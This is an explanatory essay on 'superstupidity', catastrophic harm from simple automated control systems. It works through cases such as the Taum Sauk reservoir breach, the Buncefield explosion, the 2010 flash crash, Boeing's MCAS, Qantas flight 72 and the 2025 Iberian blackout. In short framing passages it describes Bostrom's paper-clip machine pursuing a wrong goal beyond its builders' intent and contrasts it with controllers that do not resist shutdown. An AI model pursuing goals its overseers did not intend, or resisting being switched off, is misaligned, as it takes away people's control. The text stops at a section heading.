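# Superstupidity: catastrophic risk from simple automated control systems

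## What superstupidity means and how automatic control works

Superstupidity is the risk of catastrophe from automated systems that have no general intelligence. Such a system may break, or it may work exactly as designed in a situation where that is the wrong thing to do. Examples include the equipment that adjusts the angle of an airliner's nose, disconnects an overloaded power line, seals an oil well or shuts down a reactor. "Superstupidity" is a journalistic term. Engineers who work on the problem usually talk about process safety or system safety.

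*The A.I. Anxiety*, by Joel Achenbach (The Washington Post, 27 December 2015), brought the word "superstupidity" into the argument about AI. Most of the article concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and two people who worry about it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. Achenbach suggested that anyone wanting a nearer worry might "consider the opposite of superintelligence: superstupidity". His examples were deepwater wells, which can blow out and take months to reseal, and nuclear reactors, which can melt down. (Slashdot's excerpt, *The AI Anxiety*, also mentions exploding rockets, which are missing from The Week's abridged reprint, *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*.) He added that often no one person understands exactly how such a system works or what it is doing at a given moment.

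Boris Katz, an AI researcher at MIT, told Achenbach that people were "producing superstupid entities that make mistakes". He said people gave machines the power to act on sensory input under rules that nobody had fully thought through, so a machine would sometimes act wrongly, "but not because it wants to kill you".

Katz's remark is narrower than Achenbach's list. A well can blow out because of the rock and the cement, but the accident counts as superstupidity only if automatic equipment contributed by acting wrongly or failing to act. Achenbach also asked how "intelligent machines" might fail, which is slightly confusing because the equipment on a well or a reactor is not intelligent in any useful sense.

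### What the word leaves out

Other writers have used the word, or a similar one, for other worries. Earlier in 2015, the New York Times reporter Quentin Hardy had warned of "artificial stupidity". According to Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All*, Hardy meant programs over-optimized for a single task, which is fairly close to Katz's meaning. Zona-M's *Fear superstupidity, not (artificial) superintelligence* (2020) used the word for something very different, a society that worries about superintelligence and neglects the problems it already has.

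In a 2026 essay, the futurist Roger Spitz asked whether superstupidity could be as great an existential risk as superintelligence. Nearly the same text had appeared in APF's *Techistentialism* (2024), which drew on a 2022 book. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Spitz uses "superstupidity" for unpredictable machines, but also for people who over-trust algorithms and hand their decisions to them, until they "start thinking and responding like idle machines". This human folly may well matter more than anything a pump controller can do, but it has different causes and remedies, and a definition that covered both would be too broad to be useful.

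*比超级智能更先到来的，是超级愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese essay from Huxiu whose title means roughly "What arrives before superintelligence is superstupidity", relays an objection to the word itself. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that nobody calls a stone, a hurricane or a thermostat stupid, because stupidity is a mistake that only an intelligent creature can make. Krakauer is surely right about ordinary usage. The word works better as a label for a hazard, the mismatch between a fixed rule and the world, than as a judgment of the machine.

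The definition also excludes errors by learning systems. Higdon (2026), in *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart*, argued that reports of AI systems "breaking loose" show systems too unintelligent to follow basic instructions. But such systems learn their behavior from data, so nobody wrote the rule that failed. After an accident with a conventional controller, an investigator can usually find the line of the program responsible.

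Superstupidity is hardest to distinguish from the danger of a capable AI with the wrong goal. Bostrom's usual example, which Achenbach's article retells, is a machine that is asked to make paper clips and ends up converting the Earth into them. Both kinds of system do what their builders specified, and both can have goals, since even a heat-seeking missile has one, as Spitz points out. They differ in the means available to them. Bostrom's machine grows more capable and finds routes to its goal that nobody listed. A pump controller with a badly chosen target can only run the pump or stop it, and it does not resist when someone cuts the power.

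### The control loop

Katz's ingredients (sensory input, a rule and the power to act) are also the parts of a control system, which is equipment that measures a process, compares the measurement with a target and acts to correct any difference. The usual small example is a thermostat, which *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) uses to explain the work of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A water tank is a better example here because it can overflow.

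Suppose a pump fills a water tank while households draw from it. A sensor measures the water level. A controller, which may be a small computer or just a relay, compares the reading with the set point, the level the operator wants. It runs the pump when the reading is below the set point and stops it when the reading reaches the set point. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts physically on the system. The water level then rises or falls, the reading changes, and the cycle repeats, which is why engineers call it a loop.

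If the tank has cross-section $A$ and the water stands at height $h$, then

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{in} - q_{out}$$

where $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ are the flows in and out. The controller has no access to $h$, though. It has only the reading $y$. Write $y = h - e$, where $e$ is the amount by which the sensor reads low. The pump stops when $y$ reaches the set point $r$, at which moment the true level is $r + e$. With the rim at height $H$, the tank overflows whenever $e$ is greater than $H - r$. Dam engineers call the gap between water and rim the freeboard, and in this simple case it is the whole margin for error.

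So a careful designer adds a protection system, which is separate equipment that stays idle until a limit is crossed and then disconnects, shuts down or seals something. In the tank, it might be a switch near the rim that uses its own wiring to cut the pump's power when water touches it.

The control system works all day, so its faults tend to show, but the protective cut-off does nothing for months, and a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests it or needs it (a latent fault). People's incentives also differ between the two systems. At the Missouri reservoir described below, the ordinary controls stopped the pumps gently, while a protective trip stopped them abruptly and strained the water tunnels. Plant staff therefore had a standing reason to keep the protection from acting.

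### Three ways to overflow

Two real tanks overflowed within three days of each other in December 2005, and together the accidents illustrate a false reading, a wrong rule and a stuck cut-off.

The false reading comes from Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumped water to a reservoir on a leveled mountaintop and released it through turbines when demand was high. The upper reservoir had no spillway. In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, installed new pressure sensors in plastic pipes. It did not bolt the pipes to the concrete, because bolts would have pierced a new liner. The fixings worked loose and the pipes shifted. According to RIZZO, the engineering firm that investigated for AmerenUE, the water ended up about four feet higher than recorded. The federal regulator's independent panel calculated a difference of 4.2 feet by comparing the readings with a second gauge in the power station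 (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*).

Staff had noticed the pipes moving in October and lowered the last pump's automatic stop by two feet, to an elevation of 1594 feet. That was three feet below the lowest point of the wall, at 1597 feet, which was not enough to cover the four-foot error.

Early on 14 December, an operator at a distant control center stopped the last pump by hand, slightly before the automatic stop, when the display read 1593.7. By then, water had already gone over the wall. Human control made no difference because the operator's display and the automatic controls used the same sensors.

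| Elevation (feet) | Taum Sauk, December 2005 |
|---|---|
| 1593.7 | Highest level on the display |
| 1594.0 | Automatic stop for the last pump |
| 1596.0 and 1596.2 | Cut-off probes as designed |
| 1597.0 | Lowest point of the wall |
| 1597.4 and 1597.7 | Cut-off probes as investigators found them |
| 1597.6 to 1597.7 | Probable true peak of the water |

The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, and more than a billion gallons ran through a state park. The flood killed nobody, but Courthouse News reported that it washed away the caretaker's house and injured the family of five.

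The Taum Sauk reservoir was also operated under a wrong rule. Before 2004, the staff read the water level from a gauge fixed to the wall. The wall had sunk by about a foot since construction, taking the gauge with it, so a reading of 1596 feet meant a true level of 1595. The new instruments gave true elevations at first, but the operators kept filling to 1596. Although nothing had broken and the measurements had improved, the reservoir now ran a foot higher, which removed half of its two-foot freeboard.

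The second wrong rule was in the protection system. Two probes near the top of the wall were meant to stop the pumps, and in the original logic either one could do so. Hendron and colleagues found that the program was changed in December 2004 so that both probes had to be wet for sixty seconds. Somebody also raised the probes above the low point of the wall; RIZZO could only speculate that the aim was to make the plant run more smoothly. The peak levels in the table suggest that the water covered the lower probe but covered the upper one only briefly, if at all. If so, the original logic would have stopped the pump, although by then water was already spilling over the wall's lowest point. RIZZO thought the probes would likely have prevented the release altogether if they had been left at their designed heights.

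The stuck cut-off comes from Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, where a petrol tank was filling on the night of 10 December. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, the tank's gauge froze at 3:05 in the morning while petrol kept arriving. The gauge's three alarms all depended on its reading, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should have closed the inlet valves, but it had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the installers, who seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device, left it off, so the switch did not work.

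By 5:37 petrol was running out of the vents in the roof. The vapor exploded soon after six, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Again nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. Anyone could have noticed the gauge, which had been sticking on and off since August, but the missing padlock had no noticeable effect until the night the switch was needed.

Water Power Magazine reported that the staff of Missouri's utility regulator called the Taum Sauk breach "entirely avoidable" and a failure of management, because the company had known for over two months that its sensors were unreliable. The British regulators blamed management too. Both cases still fit the definition. Human decisions play some part in every such case, and here people wrote the rules and put off the repairs, but the harm came from equipment that kept pumping, or failed to stop the pumping,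 without anyone deciding that pumping should continue.

### The flash crash as a test

Achenbach's example of automation going wrong quickly was the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones industrial average dropped almost 1,000 points within minutes and then rebounded. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

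At 2:32 that afternoon, when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It was a control loop in which volume was the sensor reading, 9% was the set point, and the sell orders were the actuator.

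High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly, bought the first contracts, then sold, then passed the same positions around among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading all counted as volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. The same fund group had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that also factored in price and time.

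A toy calculation shows how such a rule can run away. Let other business in the market come to $V_0$ contracts a minute, and let each contract the program sells give rise to $m$ contracts of trading in total as it passes from hand to hand. The program then settles at a selling rate $s$ with

$$s = 0.09\,(V_0 + m s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{0.09\,V_0}{1 - 0.09\,m}$$

With $m = 1$ the program sells a little under 10% of $V_0$. With $m = 5$ it sells over 16%. Once $m$ passes about 11 there is no level to settle at, and the selling grows from minute to minute until the order runs out. (Real markets have prices, which this leaves out. But so did the program.)

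Whether the program caused the crash is disputed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites an analysis by the firm Nanex that found that the algorithm never took liquidity (roughly, it waited for buyers to come to it) and that most of its sales came after the market had hit bottom. The official figures are compatible with the second finding, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, leaving 40,000 for the recovery. Over the same 13 minutes, all the fundamental sellers, those trading for reasons other than quick resale, sold more than 80,000 net. So the program accounted for a large part of the selling pressure, but probably less than half. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", which seems about right.

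At 2:45:28 an automatic cut-off at the Chicago exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price stopped falling. CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that share prices, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME was defending its own product, but the regulators' timeline supports its claim. The circuit breakers meant to halt the whole American market never tripped, and some shares traded at a penny.

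The flash crash therefore meets nearly all of the definition, since a simple automatic rule was carried out faithfully in conditions that made it harmful. The only missing element is a physical process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control over AI, but acknowledges that it killed no one. The exchanges also agreed that evening to cancel the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all, whereas a physical event such as a flood cannot be reversed.

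A strict definition of superstupidity requires a control or protection system that acts on a physical process, with physical harm as the result. This includes flight controls, grid relays, emergency seals on oil wells and reactor cooling systems. It excludes the flash crash and any blowout or meltdown in which automatic equipment played no part. A loose definition includes any fixed-rule automation that can do serious damage before people can intervene, so trading programs qualify. Neither definition covers people who trust a chatbot too much, or Bostrom's paper clip machine. The strict definition is narrower than what Achenbach had in mind, but the evidence for it is much better because investigators can compare the last recorded reading with physical evidence, such as a watermark on a wall, after an accident.

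## Flawed instructions carried out correctly: aircraft flight controls

A component is reliable if it does what its specification calls for, and a system is safe if it does not cause harm. Reliability often improves safety, as it does in a brake, but it does not guarantee it. A program can follow its specification on every flight and still kill people if the specification calls for the wrong action in some situation. The fault then lies in the requirements, the statements of what a system must do that engineers write before they build it.

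Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993, is a compact example. Its software let the engines' thrust reversers open only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the landing gear on both sides. There was a good reason for this rule. A reverser that opens in the air can destroy an aircraft, and one had done so to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991. At Warsaw, though, the pilots expected a crosswind and landed with one wing low on a wet runway, and the left gear came down about nine seconds after the right. For those nine seconds the software, with nothing wrong with it, kept the reversers shut. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. (It was also going fast and had a tailwind, so the lost seconds were not the only cause.)

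Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that most software-related accidents result from requirements that are incomplete or rest on wrong assumptions, and relatively few from coding mistakes. The evidence includes case studies of lost spacecraft that Leveson published in 2004. One of these spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, probably shut off its engines about 40 meters above the surface of Mars in 1999 because its software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown. Engineers knew that the leg sensors could give such false signals, but the software requirements did not mention this problem.

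Counts of errors are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory classified 387 software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and traced the safety-related ones mainly to missing or misunderstood requirements. In *Out of Control*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed 44% of 34 incidents with industrial control systems to the specification, far more than to any other stage. However, the incidents were not a random sample.

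So "most" is plausible but poorly measured. The claim is also a little too easy to confirm, because after almost any accident someone can think of a requirement that would have prevented it and call its absence the cause. It is more informative to ask whether the designers had the relevant fact and wrote a rule that ignored it, as they did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a small piece of software that contributed to two crashes within five months that killed 346 people. Several official bodies investigated it, including the accident investigators of Indonesia (2019) and Ethiopia (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) (2019), aviation authorities from ten countries and regions in a joint review (2019), and the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020).

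The MAX's control columns move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, through cables and hydraulics. In a full fly-by-wire aircraft, computers would turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the whole small wing at the tail, which an electric motor tilts to keep the aircraft balanced, or "in trim". A badly tilted stabilizer can overpower the elevators.

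Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced lift that tended to push the nose up. Without MCAS, the pilot would have felt the control column grow lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require it to grow heavier. MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down and restore the expected feel.

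In the first design, MCAS worked only in steep turns at high speed. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed a similar problem at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing extended the function to cover it. Slower air exerts less force on the stabilizer, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall doesn't involve a high g-force. Each change made sense for its purpose, but together they allowed a single false signal to trigger a function that could move the stabilizer four times as far. The joint review found that Boeing did not update all the certification documents to match.

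The MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS took its signal from only one of them on any given flight. The other vane's reading was already available on board, but MCAS was not required to compare the two.

MCAS could also repeat itself. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt and reverse it with a thumb switch. But if the angle of attack still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again, and a broken vane reads high all the time. Suppose that the pilot takes back $c$ degrees after each activation. After $n$ rounds the stabilizer has moved nose-down by

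$$n\,(2.5 - c)$$

A pilot who reverses the full 2.5 degrees after each MCAS activation can keep doing so indefinitely, but if the pilot reverses only 2 degrees each time, the stabilizer will have moved 5 degrees nose-down after ten activations, which is roughly all the nose-down travel available. On older 737s, pulling the column back would have stopped a runaway stabilizer. MCAS bypassed that cut-off because it was designed to operate while the pilot was pulling back.

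Boeing's hazard assessment allowed this design because it assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted MCAS activation. Aviation regulators sort failures by severity. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, reasoning that pilots would notice the movement, correct it and, if necessary, switch off the electric trim, all of which they already trained for. It judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because pilots would correct each of them. The major classification made a single sensor acceptable, whereas a more severe one would have required much stronger evidence or a second sensor.

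Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, in line with regulators' guidance. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the moving stabilizer but not the other effects of a broken vane on the flight deck, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots had to pick out the trim problem from among these other signals.

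On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a newly fitted vane read 21 degrees too high. The captain reversed MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, another crew in the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had switched off the electric trim and landed safely. In March 2019, a vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after takeoff. The crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the trim back on, MCAS ran again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

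MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but one other part of the software did not. A warning that the two vanes disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display. The redesign that let the MAX return to service in late 2020 changed the specification for MCAS. It now compares both vanes, acts once per event, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column.

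### Was MCAS a management failure?

Many people who know the case would call MCAS a failure of management rather than of software, and they have a lot of evidence. Boeing wanted MAX pilots to need no new simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if its pilots did need it. A senior Boeing pilot asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its life, and the FAA let it keep flying. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

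The objection is right about who was to blame, and it explains why the flaw survived so many chances to remove it, but the flaw still mattered. If the same managers had hidden a version of MCAS that compared two vanes, there would have been a scandal but probably no crashes. As at Taum Sauk, the equipment did the harm without anyone deciding that it should. The objection does threaten any general lesson about software, because if requirements go this wrong only in badly run companies, the remedy is better companies and stricter regulators. But an accident ten years earlier suggests that requirements can go this wrong even in companies that aren't badly run.

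### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, a fly-by-wire Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers pitched the nose down without any command from the pilots. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 seriously.

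The A330 had three separate units that measured its motion and the air around it, and each supplied its own value for the angle of attack. The flight control computers compared the three values. If the values agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second. If the first or second suddenly departed from the other two, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, which was normally long enough for a brief glitch to pass.

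That afternoon unit 1 began sending spikes, brief false values that it marked as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor was probably attaching the label for one quantity to the number for another, so that the computers received an unrelated number as an angle of attack. A single spike did no harm, because the computers used the remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead of live data. But if a second spike arrived just as they returned to live data, it was included in the average. For example, a true angle of 2 degrees and a spike of 50 give an average of 26, far beyond the angle at which the wing would stall.

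The computers then commanded the nose down, as they should in a real stall. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft dropped 650 feet. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to the airfield at Learmonth. Such protections have probably saved many lives. When a sensor fault disabled them on Air France 447 in 2009, the pilots stalled the A330 and it crashed into the Atlantic.

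Unlike MCAS, the Airbus system compared three sensors, but its rule for comparing them had a 1.2-second gap. The ATSB described no concealment or commercial pressure. It reported that peer reviews, a system safety assessment, and tests and simulations from the design work of 1991 and 1992 had all missed the gap. No test program can try every timing of every false signal. The sensor unit also met its reliability specifications, and its built-in tests were designed to catch nearly every fault, but not this one. The same unit on the same aircraft had produced spikes in 2006 without disrupting the flight, and had worked normally after it was switched off and on again.

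This was the only such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister the A340, or about 3.6 per hundred million hours, though one event is a poor basis for a rate. As with MCAS, whether the rate is acceptable depends on the severity class, but here the investigators assigned the class after the event, using flight data. The ATSB classed the event as hazardous and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The rate was a little over a third of the permitted rate for hazardous events, but would have been about 36 times the limit had the event been classed as catastrophic. Airbus redesigned the algorithm even though the rate was within the limit for hazardous events.

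Flight 72 is therefore fairly good evidence against the management objection. A careful company with redundant sensors and a cooperative regulator still produced a rule that was wrong in one rare case. Good management seems to have made the failure rare. The A330 family flew for well over a decade before the flaw hurt anyone, and nobody died, while the first MAX crash came within a year and a half of the type's first airline flights.

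### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 another Airbus, JetBlue flight 1230, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air over the Gulf of Mexico. The A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark. According to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was passing between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet. But 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an independent site's copy of the NTSB's findings.

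Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus warned airlines that the elevator and aileron computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran a recent software version, L104. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the alert. The same day, the European and American regulators issued emergency directives requiring airlines to reinstall the earlier version, L103+, on each affected aircraft before its next flight. Airlines could still fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. The regulators acted because, in the worst case, the elevator could move violently enough to break the aircraft.

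Airbus (2025) put the number of aircraft potentially affected at around 6,000, and by 1 December fewer than 100 of them were still waiting for the fix. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, estimated three hours' labor, or $255, for each of about 550 aircraft on the US register. The recall was so large because every aircraft with L104 had the same weakness from the day of the update, whereas a worn part fails on one aircraft at a time.

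The official theory is that a high-energy particle struck a chip and flipped a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. According to *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather center STCE, Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything else. It is doubtful, however, that the particle came from the sun. In University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), two radiation scientists found it "somewhat puzzling" that Airbus spoke of intense solar radiation, because levels that day were normal for the altitude. The STCE thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. A solar storm on 11 November did briefly raise radiation at cruising height to almost ten times normal. L104 was still in use then, more than two weeks before the recall, yet the directives cite only the JetBlue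 event. If L104 was vulnerable to stray particles, the failure must have required a rather specific kind of hit.

Dewi Daniels, a safety engineer who helped write the industry's standard for aircraft software, suggests why new software would make a computer more sensitive to particles in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026). Bits flip fairly often at altitude, so designers have several channels do the same calculation and outvote any that disagrees. They can also have the software keep three copies of every critical value. Daniels worked on A380 landing gear software that did this. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function with no such copies and no cross-check by the other channels, but calls this a guess.

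If the guess is right, the recall belongs with MCAS and flight 72 as a case of missing requirements. As in those cases, the fault would also have come from a safety measure, since the update was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. But the evidence is much weaker than for the older accidents. In July 2026 the European regulator replaced its emergency order with a permanent one, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's preliminary account, released in January 2026, is equally tentative in raising a concern about the software's design. Daniels noted in May that the investigation was still open and that Airbus had released nothing further.

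### The 737 MAX software fault of 2026

The most recent case also involves the 737 MAX, but not MCAS. In August 2026 Boeing told airlines about a fault in new versions of the flight management software, which steers the aircraft along a planned route. AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX* identifies the versions as 14 and 14.1. The automatic vertical guidance may drop out if the pilots fly a precision approach with the autopilot engaged, abandon the landing (a "go-around"), and then change the programmed flight plan.

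Losing guidance is a milder failure than MCAS, which pushed the aircraft toward the ground, but pilots have to fly the climb themselves at a busy moment close to the ground. Boeing said that established procedures cover this and that there was no immediate safety concern. *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue* (Walsh, 2026) reports that at the end of September the FAA had not found an immediate risk to aircraft in service either, but was still investigating. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that it would not approve the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, until Boeing had resolved the problem. Southwest and United asked Boeing to hold back deliveries of aircraft with the new software.

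## Local protection that spreads a failure: power grids

Flawed flight software endangers each aircraft separately, even when thousands run the same version. In a power grid, wires join the parts, so a failure in one place changes the current and voltage around it almost at once. This can start a cascade, in which each failure shifts a load or disturbance that causes the next. Protection systems often cause these shifts by disconnecting a line or power plant to save it from damage. Each disconnection is usually justified, but the rest of the grid has to absorb the loss. If enough protection systems act, a whole country can lose power with hardly any equipment broken.

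### Frequency, voltage and relays

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and the large generators on a grid turn in step with this frequency. Wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce what customers use at each moment. When they produce too little, they slow down and the frequency falls. When they produce too much, it rises. Large deviations can damage turbines, so if the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand match again. Engineers call this load shedding.

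Frequency is normally the same throughout a grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies from place to place. Europe's main long-distance lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage that falls too low can make a grid unstable, and voltage that rises too high can break through insulation.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), and useful power in megawatts (MW). Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long power line's electric field supplies a roughly constant amount of reactive power, while its magnetic field absorbs more as the current grows, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage.

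A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one location. When the measurement crosses a set limit, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects a line, transformer or generator. This disconnection, called a trip, can take less than a tenth of a second. The relay has no information about whether the rest of the grid can operate without the equipment.

Suppose that three lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 70 MW each to a city. A tree falls on one of them and it trips, as it should. The city still uses 210 MW, so the other two lines now carry 105 MW each. Their relays trip them for overload, and the city loses all its power although only one line had anything wrong with it. In general, if $n$ lines carry $L$ each and one of them trips, the others carry

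$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,L$$

With three lines that can each carry 100 MW, the grid can survive the loss of one only if each line normally carries no more than 66.7 MW. Grid operators call the requirement to survive the loss of any one component the N-1 criterion. The operators of this small grid violated it by loading each line just over 3 MW above that level.

The relays in this example are stricter than most real ones. A line carrying 5% more than its limit heats up and sags over many minutes, which would give an operator time to disconnect 10 MW of customers and keep supplying the other 200 MW. The cascade happens because the relays disconnect lines long before the overload would damage them.

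### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a sunny Monday, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published a 472-page final report in March 2026 and found no single cause. The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), described the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, in that the voltage was too high.

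The trouble began half an hour earlier with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel traced the first to unstable power converters in southern Spain. The second was a familiar swing between distant parts of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France followed their agreed procedure, cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. This stopped the oscillations but spread less power over more lines, so the voltage rose. It was still within limits at 12:32.

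| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW trips in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
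| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The collapse took less than 90 seconds from the first rise in voltage, and only 27 seconds from the Granada trip.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, as the rules then allowed. This means that their reactive power $Q$ was always the same proportion of their useful power $P$. At a power factor of 0.98, for example,

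$$Q = P\tan(\arccos 0.98) \approx 0.2\,P$$

The plants were absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants cut their output by about 500 MW. According to a calculation in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), this reduced the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 MVAr, just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Plants that adjusted to the voltage would have absorbed more. As with MCAS, the equipment followed a flawed requirement, and in this case people had already noticed the flaw. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research center, says that Spain's grid operator had asked for new rules and was waiting for the regulator's approval.

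Then the transformer near Granada tripped. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 MVAr, so losing them raised the voltage more than the whole preceding change in output had. Albustami and Taha give the voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side just before the trip as 417.9 kV, which is below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. But the relay responded to the voltage on the other side, where it was too high. The grid operator's main screens could therefore show an acceptable voltage while a relay was about to trip.

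Spain's grid also had very little voltage margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some owners had cut the margin further by setting their relays to trip below the level the rules required, or to trip instantly where a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the Spanish government's investigation also found that some plants disconnected before the voltage had passed the legal limit.

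Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power. Staff connected and disconnected these large coils by hand, and they had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and nobody had time to connect the rest. Conventional power stations were also supposed to help, but several of them met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no financial penalty for missing them.

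### Why load shedding did not help

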